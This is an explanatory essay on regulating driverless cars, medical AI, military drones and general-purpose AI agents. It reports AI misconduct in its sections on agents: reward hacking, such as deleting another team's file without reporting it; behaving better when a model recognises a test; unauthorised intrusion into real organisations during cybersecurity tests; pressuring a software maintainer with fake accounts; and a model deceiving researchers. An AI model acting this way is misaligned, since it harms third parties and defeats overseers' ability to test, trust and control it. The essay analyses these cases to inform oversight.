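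*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have the new command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Review by three of the department's most senior officials suits a handful of expensive programmes. If dozens of new drones arrive each year and their software changes every month, those officials will have to delegate reviews to people with the time and skill to do them. Otherwise, they will either hold up the programme or approve papers they have barely read.

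### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. UN secretary-general António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Before a conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. Participants agreed only to keep talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be binding.

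Voting rules explain part of the difference between autonomous weapons and driverless cars. Blocking the UN's new driving regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of the member countries. The weapons talks work by consensus under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons.

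The incentives differ too. A carmaker gains from common rules because it can sell the same car in many countries, whereas an army that accepts a limit may fear that its enemy won't. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Depending on its software, the same drone could wait for an operator's approval before each strike or attack without it. An inspector who examined it on the ground could not be sure which software it would run in a war.

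## General-purpose AI models and agents

Each system discussed so far had a job that an assessor could describe, such as finding a runway. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and its developer did not build it for any one of them. The same model might draft a contract, write software or look for security holes in a company's network. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it run programs, send emails or make payments. Regulators have to decide what to require of the developer before anyone knows most of the model's uses.

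### Where the usual steps fail

A driverless taxi's operating limits might exclude freeways and snow. An AI agent's nearest equivalent is a set of permissions. A company that uses an agent to pay its bills could let it pay only known suppliers, and no more than €5,000 at a time. The bank's software could enforce both limits whatever the agent did. But the model's developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and can't list the permissions each will grant.

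The human benchmark for agents is also unclear. A regulator can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent driver, but one agent might do the work of both a bookkeeper and a programmer, with hundreds of copies running at once.

New versions also arrive too quickly for a long record to build up. In Bishop and colleagues' method, a clean record justifies confidence only while the system stays the same. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a regulator required a year of experience with one version, newer versions would be out before the year ended.

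The last difficulty is that some models' recorded reasoning mentions that they may be in a test, and their behaviour can change as a result. This problem doesn't arise with brakes or tumour detectors. Suppose an agent would break a rule in 20% of real cases, but it recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rule in all of those. Testers would measure a violation rate of only 2%.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

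For these models, developers and lawmakers rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. A model that reaches one has become more dangerous, so these thresholds work the opposite way from those for melanoma software. For example, if a model could break into a well-defended network without help, its developer might have to block most hacking requests, give the full version only to vetted customers and guard the model's files against theft.

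It is easier to test what a model can do than how it will behave, because a model that breaks into a practice network once has shown that it can. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have given it a fair chance. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models in July 2026 with internet access and some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

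Lawmakers also wanted a threshold that a company could check before testing its model, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but it is only a rough guide to a model's ability, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computation.

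Four other tools accompany the thresholds:

- **Tests of conduct** check whether an agent keeps to its instructions when breaking them would help it finish the task.
- **Published safety frameworks** are documents in which a developer sets out its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.
- **Incident reports** tell an authority, and sometimes the public, when something has gone wrong.
- **Outside audits** check whether the developer did what it promised.

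The framework matters most because the audit and many of the tests depend on the commitments the company makes in it. It has the same weakness as a procedural standard, since the company sets its own requirements.

### The EU and three American states

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. The European Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not give developers a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

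In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and California also protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

| | EU | California | New York |
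|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

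The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California or New York would be 0.002% of its revenue, so damage to the company's reputation probably matters more there than the penalty.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can readily check whether a company ran the tests in its framework, but it is harder to judge whether those were the right tests. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its own tests had missed something serious.

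### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures what NIST and others call "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

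Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest rate adds up. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. A company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks would expect about eight cases. The rates are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the chance of at least one case in 100 runs could be 70% or nearly 100%.

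An average over 25 scenarios may not match the cheating rate that a particular customer would see. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. A company whose tasks all resembled that one scenario would see about 20 cases in 100 runs, while a company whose tasks resembled the other 24 might see none. Buyers therefore need the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

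Runs also stop being independent when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs 100 agents as a team might go longer without a first case than the formula predicts, or see dozens in an afternoon.

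Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to please them, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy for them. A good score on cheating doesn't guarantee a good score on other tests. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, so a regulator would need separate criteria for cheating and for resisting hidden instructions.

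A July 2026 study by Britain's AISI also found cheating in cybersecurity tests. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models cheated, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they called the conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

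### What the 2026 incidents showed about tests

In many cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first Anthropic mostly blamed that error, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation in their recorded reasoning.

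In September, Anthropic revised that explanation. Its researchers restarted the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original record and changed the evidence available to the model. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. They also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote.

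Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no sign of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them and the two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly reasoning that the setting was simulated.

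One of Anthropic's earlier choices probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task had no legitimate solution. The version without those exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the drop was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls this a mistake. More test runs might have prevented it, but a stricter pass mark might not have, because nobody could tell such a small drop from chance.

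In the British incident, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so there was no configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

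The institute's researchers then replayed that case in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Even when the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

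Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing it. But observed behaviour is also open to dispute, since a developer can dismiss bad behaviour by arguing that the model took the setting for a simulation, and a critic can dismiss good behaviour by arguing that it recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think test recognition may account for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it identified the simulation in its reasoning too often for them to trust the results.

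They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This is good advice, because Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation can do real damage if that belief is wrong. Good conduct in a test deserves less weight, particularly if the model's reasoning mentions the test.

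### A model that its maker held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

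OpenAI therefore refused a model because of its conduct, not because it lacked ability. Like Baier's babysitter, the model had gone beyond what people had entrusted to it. The more independently an agent works, the less people can check what it did, so deception that would be a nuisance in a chatbot can be a reason to refuse an agent.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of what its tests found. It gives less assurance about the next model, because no regulator had to approve the release and OpenAI set the standard for release, ran the tests and judged the results. OpenAI could therefore also lower the standard when a rival was ahead. The delay was short. By 17 November, Gray Swan had tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that it had the lowest cheating rate of any model in its test.

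### Licences, rules for each use, or disclosure

Requiring a licence before release would let someone who doesn't profit from a model decide whether it can be released. Thousands of customers may connect a new model to their systems within days, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. If the developer has published the model's files, nobody can recall them. OpenAI was able to stop a launch before release, and a licence requirement would mean the public didn't have to rely on a developer's willingness to do so.

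The objection to licensing is that the authority might not know what to test. Anthropic's audits missed the problem even though the company had full access to its own models. It calls building evaluations that reliably catch every failure before deployment "an unsolved problem". An authority with less access would probably do no better, and its approval might lead hospitals and banks to check less for themselves.

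Others would regulate each use rather than the model itself. A banking regulator knows what can go wrong with payments, so it can set operating limits for a bill-paying agent, choose a benchmark and test the agent under realistic conditions. Regulators could then use all the methods that work for cars and medical software. However, the model in the British incident was being used in a government test, and the software maintainer had no part in it. No sector's regulator would have been responsible for protecting that person. Dozens of regulators would also have to examine the same model separately, and most of them would know less about it than its developer.

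Disclosure and liability put the burden on the developer, which knows the most about its models. The law doesn't have to specify a test, so it doesn't go out of date with each new model version. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for better tests. Published reports let outsiders correct mistakes. Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too generous to its models, and anyone can now compare it with its second account.

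But a company can report only what it finds. In August 2026, Anthropic identified a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and then searched about 481 million records for others. A less diligent company would have had less to report, and a 72-hour deadline does little about an incident that nobody has noticed. Liability is also harder to assign when several parties contribute to the harm. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner built the faulty test environment, Anthropic trained the model, and the model's safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests. A court could spend years dividing the blame, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed the company's value.

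The evidence from 2026 supports disclosure for every large developer, because nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour well enough to base a licence mainly on that prediction. A licence is easier to justify for a model that could help someone kill many people or shut down a power grid, because testers can establish such an ability more reliably than they can predict behaviour, and an inspector can check whether the safeguards work. For ordinary work such as paying bills, rules for each use offer more protection than disclosure or licensing, provided that something other than the agent enforces the limits. The bank's €5,000 cap, for example, would hold even if the agent concluded that the money wasn't real.

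## Approving in stages, monitoring and withdrawing approval

A regulator that is unsure about a system can approve it in stages. A driverless-taxi company might start with a supervised trial, in which a safety driver can take over, then run a driverless service in one district, expand it, and finally operate across the state. Each stage produces evidence for the next and limits the harm if the regulator has misjudged the car. If the regulator loses confidence, it can move the company back a stage.

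### What should unlock each stage

Suppose that the benchmark allows one serious crash per five million miles, but the regulator approves a car that is really five times as dangerous. For every million miles, the car would cause 0.8 more serious crashes than the benchmark allows. With invented mileages, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to start it | Miles before the next review | Extra serious crashes if the car is five times as dangerous |
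|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised trial** | Simulation and track results, and trained safety drivers | 100,000 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| **Limited service** | A fix for each fault that made a safety driver take over, a reviewed safety case, and a support line that fire crews have tried | 2 million | 1.6 |
| **Expansion** | An explanation for every crash and near miss, and test miles on each new type of road | 20 million | 16 |
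| **Full service** | A crash rate based on enough miles to compare with the benchmark, and monitoring that has already caught real faults | 200 million a year | 160 a year |

The early stages limit harm well, but their crash records are weak evidence of safety. A car five times as dangerous as the benchmark would have about a 14% chance of completing the two million miles of limited service without a serious crash. The mileage also grows faster than a clean record alone could justify. In Bishop and colleagues' example, each stage could involve at most three times as much driving as all earlier stages combined. A regulator that allows a tenfold increase therefore needs other evidence, such as the cause of each near miss.

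California approves autonomous vehicles in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles. The miles must cover the conditions in which the company wants to operate, according to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. An applicant for a driverless service must also submit a year of data on collisions, hard braking and stranded cars. To amend the permit's operating terms later, the company must update its safety case and, for most vehicles, drive another 25,000 test miles.

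A minimum mileage requirement controls when a company can start a stage but doesn't limit how many cars it can then run. In 2023 San Francisco asked the state to expand driverless taxis incrementally (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC*, 2023). The Public Utilities Commission instead approved paid rides without limiting fleet size, less than two months before the Cruise crash.

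### When to suspend

Once a fleet is in service, the regulator needs a rule for when to stop it. At one serious crash per five million miles, the benchmark allows four in 20 million miles. But a fleet that exactly matched the benchmark would have five or more about 37% of the time, just through bad luck, so the rule has to allow for chance. If crashes happen independently and a fleet should have λ of them on average, the probability of exactly *k* is

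λ^*k* × *e*^(−λ) / *k*!

Adding up these probabilities shows how often each rule would go wrong:

| Suspend if 20 million miles bring at least | False alarm: the fleet matches the benchmark, but the regulator suspends it | Miss: the crash rate has doubled, but the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **5 serious crashes** | 37% | 10% |
| **7 serious crashes** | 11% | 31% |
| **9 serious crashes** | 2% | 59% |

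A regulator that suspends a fleet at nine crashes will rarely suspend a safe one, but it will miss a doubled crash rate more often than it detects one. If it waited for 100 million miles of data, it could suspend at 30 crashes, and would then wrongly suspend a safe fleet about 2% of the time and miss a doubled rate about 4% of the time. But by then a fleet with a doubled rate would have caused about 20 extra serious crashes. Waymo drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, but a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than four years to cover that distance.

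The regulator could also repeat the 20-million-mile check. Three checks in a row would miss a doubled crash rate only about 21% of the time. But a fleet that matched the benchmark would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks. Two limits would be better, with seven crashes leading to an investigation and a freeze on new cars, and nine leading to a suspension. The regulator should still be able to act after a single crash if its cause could recur in every car.

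Events that are more common than serious crashes, such as near misses, give an earlier warning. Suppose there are 25 near misses for every serious crash, and the benchmark fleet has 100 near misses in 20 million miles. If the regulator investigates when a fleet reaches 121 over the same distance, it will have a false alarm about 2% of the time and will almost always detect a doubling of the near-miss rate. This works only if near misses and crashes rise together. An update that makes cars brake harder for pedestrians might raise the near-miss count while reducing injuries, so a rise in near misses is a better reason to investigate than to suspend approval.

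Rule violations and complaints can reveal dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. Great Britain's draft safety principles will also guide regulation after vehicles are on the road (Bourne, 2026, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). A pattern of bad driving could therefore count against a vehicle that had never crashed.

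### The school-bus recall

Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this software might identify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

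On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency knew of only one incident, but it considered earlier ones highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

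Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the district's statement that five violations had happened in November, after Waymo reported updating its software. Those violations were weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

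On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars and reported 12 citations and no collisions. Every car already had the new software, but the recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, so NHTSA could check whether the remedy worked.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigation board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. The November update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, but a rule requiring the car to wait until the stop arm retracts might have kept it from passing the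 bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. It also reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

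The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. If 20 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after, the weekly number would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.5, even as the fleet drove more miles. A lack of citations doesn't show that the fix worked, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. A better measure would be how many times Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus for every 1,000 they met. NHTSA may be able to calculate this rate, because it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

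A suspension rule based on crashes would have missed this fault. The evidence came from a news report, school officials and Waymo's own monitoring. Regulators in places where school buses have no cameras may receive fewer complaints about the same behaviour.

Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones followed a similar course. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven cars that entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after each set of incidents, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

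In June, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return. After three cars drove into another construction zone in November, the DMV banned them from freeways and took over that decision. Once a repair has failed, it is better for the regulator to decide, provided its officials can judge the evidence. Restricting operations can also allow time to develop a repair. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent remedy for a fault that could send cars into floodwater.

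### Cruise and the missing video

Waymo kept most of its service running through these investigations, but Cruise lost its driverless permits 22 days after its crash. California DMV (2023) stated in the suspension order that, the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that stopped before the dragging began and did not tell them about the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the rest of the video on 13 October.

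California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance as well as misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds for the suspension. The car reached 7 mph while dragging the pedestrian, and officials doubted that Cruise's other cars would behave better.

Withheld information is harder to deal with than a driving fault. A regulator can keep a car that fails in construction zones off freeways, but no operating limit helps if the company hides what its cars do. Treating concealment more harshly than a fault also gives companies a reason to report faults, because if both were punished equally, a company that found a fault would lose less by hiding it.

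The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, which returned the company to the first stage. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. Within three days the company grounded its whole driverless fleet (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*).

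### When an updated system needs new approval

Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a software update, which is a good reason for regulators to examine updates. But updates also repair faults, and a review delays the repair. Waymo took 18 days from deciding to deploy its fix to finishing the rollout. If a regulator had taken three months to approve the fix, the cars would have kept the fault for longer or the company would have had to take them off the road. In California, a maker must not let a privately owned car drive itself until the car has the latest validated updates for safety, changes in traffic law and maps.

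The FDA tries to avoid delays in updating medical devices by approving some changes in advance. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests and the device keeps its intended use.

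For the melanoma software described earlier, a plan might let the maker retrain the model on new images from the same types of camera. Each new version would have to reach 90% recall and 80% specificity on images the developers had never seen, and meet the recall minimum for each skin type the approval covers. If a new version failed, the maker would keep the old one. Letting patients use the software at home would need a new application, because patients can't check its output as a doctor can.

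Such a plan needs fixed minimums, because small changes add up. If each update were allowed to lower recall by one percentage point, ten updates could lower it from 95% to 85%. The maker should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally approved. The FDA also has to trust the maker to run the tests honestly, so it should check some of the results.

The AI Act takes a similar approach. A change to a high-risk system can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment if it alters the system's purpose, or if it was unplanned and affects the system's compliance with the Act. Changes that the maker documented in the original assessment don't count. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that authorities applying this rule have to decide whether an updated system is still the same system.

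Ferrario imagines software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak that mostly affects older people, the maker retrains it every night for about a month, changes its fairness rules and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The software's accuracy stays stable and the maker insists it is the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

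According to Ferrario, a system stays the same only if its function, the requirements it has to meet to work properly, and how well it meets them all stay the same. The triage software still sorts patients, but the new fairness rules and explanations changed its requirements, so it is a different system unless the maker had planned those changes in advance.

The first two conditions are useful because an inspector can check them by comparing two versions of a document. The third is too strict if taken literally, since a more accurate version would count as a new system, which would discourage the maker from improving it. A permitted range would solve that. Ferrario also uses a single overall level to summarise how well a system meets all its requirements, which can hide trade-offs just as a combined accuracy score does. For example, faster results could offset more mistakes with older patients.

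The maker in the example has also licensed its software to twelve institutions. If engineers at each one altered their copy, a good record at one hospital would no longer be reliable evidence of how the software performs at the others. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies are the same system. A practical remedy would be to record each copy's version and local changes, and to report errors separately for each version.

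### Who answers after a failure

When a system hurts someone, the maker may be held responsible if the design was faulty, the operator if it ignored the operating limits or neglected maintenance, and the user if she misused the system despite clear instructions. With driverless taxis, the maker and the operator are often the same company. Waymo owned every car in both recalls, so it couldn't blame another owner for carelessness.

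Responsibility is harder to assign when the roles are separate. If X-ray software misses a tumour it should have found, the patient may have a claim against the maker. If the hospital used the software to send patients home when the maker had approved it only for ordering the queue, most of the blame belongs to the hospital. If both had changed the software, as in Ferrario's example, a court would need to know which change caused the error, so records of each version matter for compensation as well as safety.

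The law can settle some questions of liability in advance. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, an authorised company is responsible for how a vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while it does. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make its maker liable for defects introduced by the maker's updates. California requires makers of driverless cars to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. This reduces the risk that an injured person wins in court but the company can't pay, though it doesn't decide who was at fault.

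Penalties written for human drivers have little effect on a large company. Austin's school district issued $300 tickets, so tickets for all 19 violations would have cost Waymo only $5,700. NHTSA could seek up to $27,874 a day if Waymo failed to answer its questions, and the DMV can take away the permit a company needs to do business in California.

### Why reliance makes withdrawal harder

Suspending a 50-car trial inconveniences few people, but suspending a service that carries a third of a city's night-time passengers could strand people who can't drive and lead some others to drive drunk.

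Under the earlier formula for approval, the regulator had to be more than 90% confident that a system was safe when wrongly approving it was nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Suppose that the city then cuts its night buses because everyone takes driverless taxis, so losing the taxis would do three times as much harm as before. Wrongly keeping the service would now be only three times as bad as wrongly stopping it, and the regulator should let it continue if it is more than 75% confident that it is safe, even though the cars are no safer than before. A company could take advantage of this by growing quickly so that the city comes to depend on its service.

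Private ownership would make withdrawing approval more disruptive. California's rules require makers to tell buyers that using a self-driving car depends on the maker keeping a valid permit. A suspension could stop thousands of people from using a feature they had paid for, because of a fault they didn't cause. Hospitals can become dependent too, since a clinic that had replaced half its radiologists with screening software could not rehire them in a week if the software lost approval.

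Regulators can reduce this dependence by restricting only the part of a service that has failed, as the DMV did with its freeway ban. They can also make expansion conditional on a plan that shows how passengers would travel, or who would read the scans, if the system were suddenly withdrawn. A taxi company might have to help pay for some night buses, and a hospital might have to keep enough radiologists in practice. The best time to demand such a plan is before the expansion, while the company still needs approval and people have other options.
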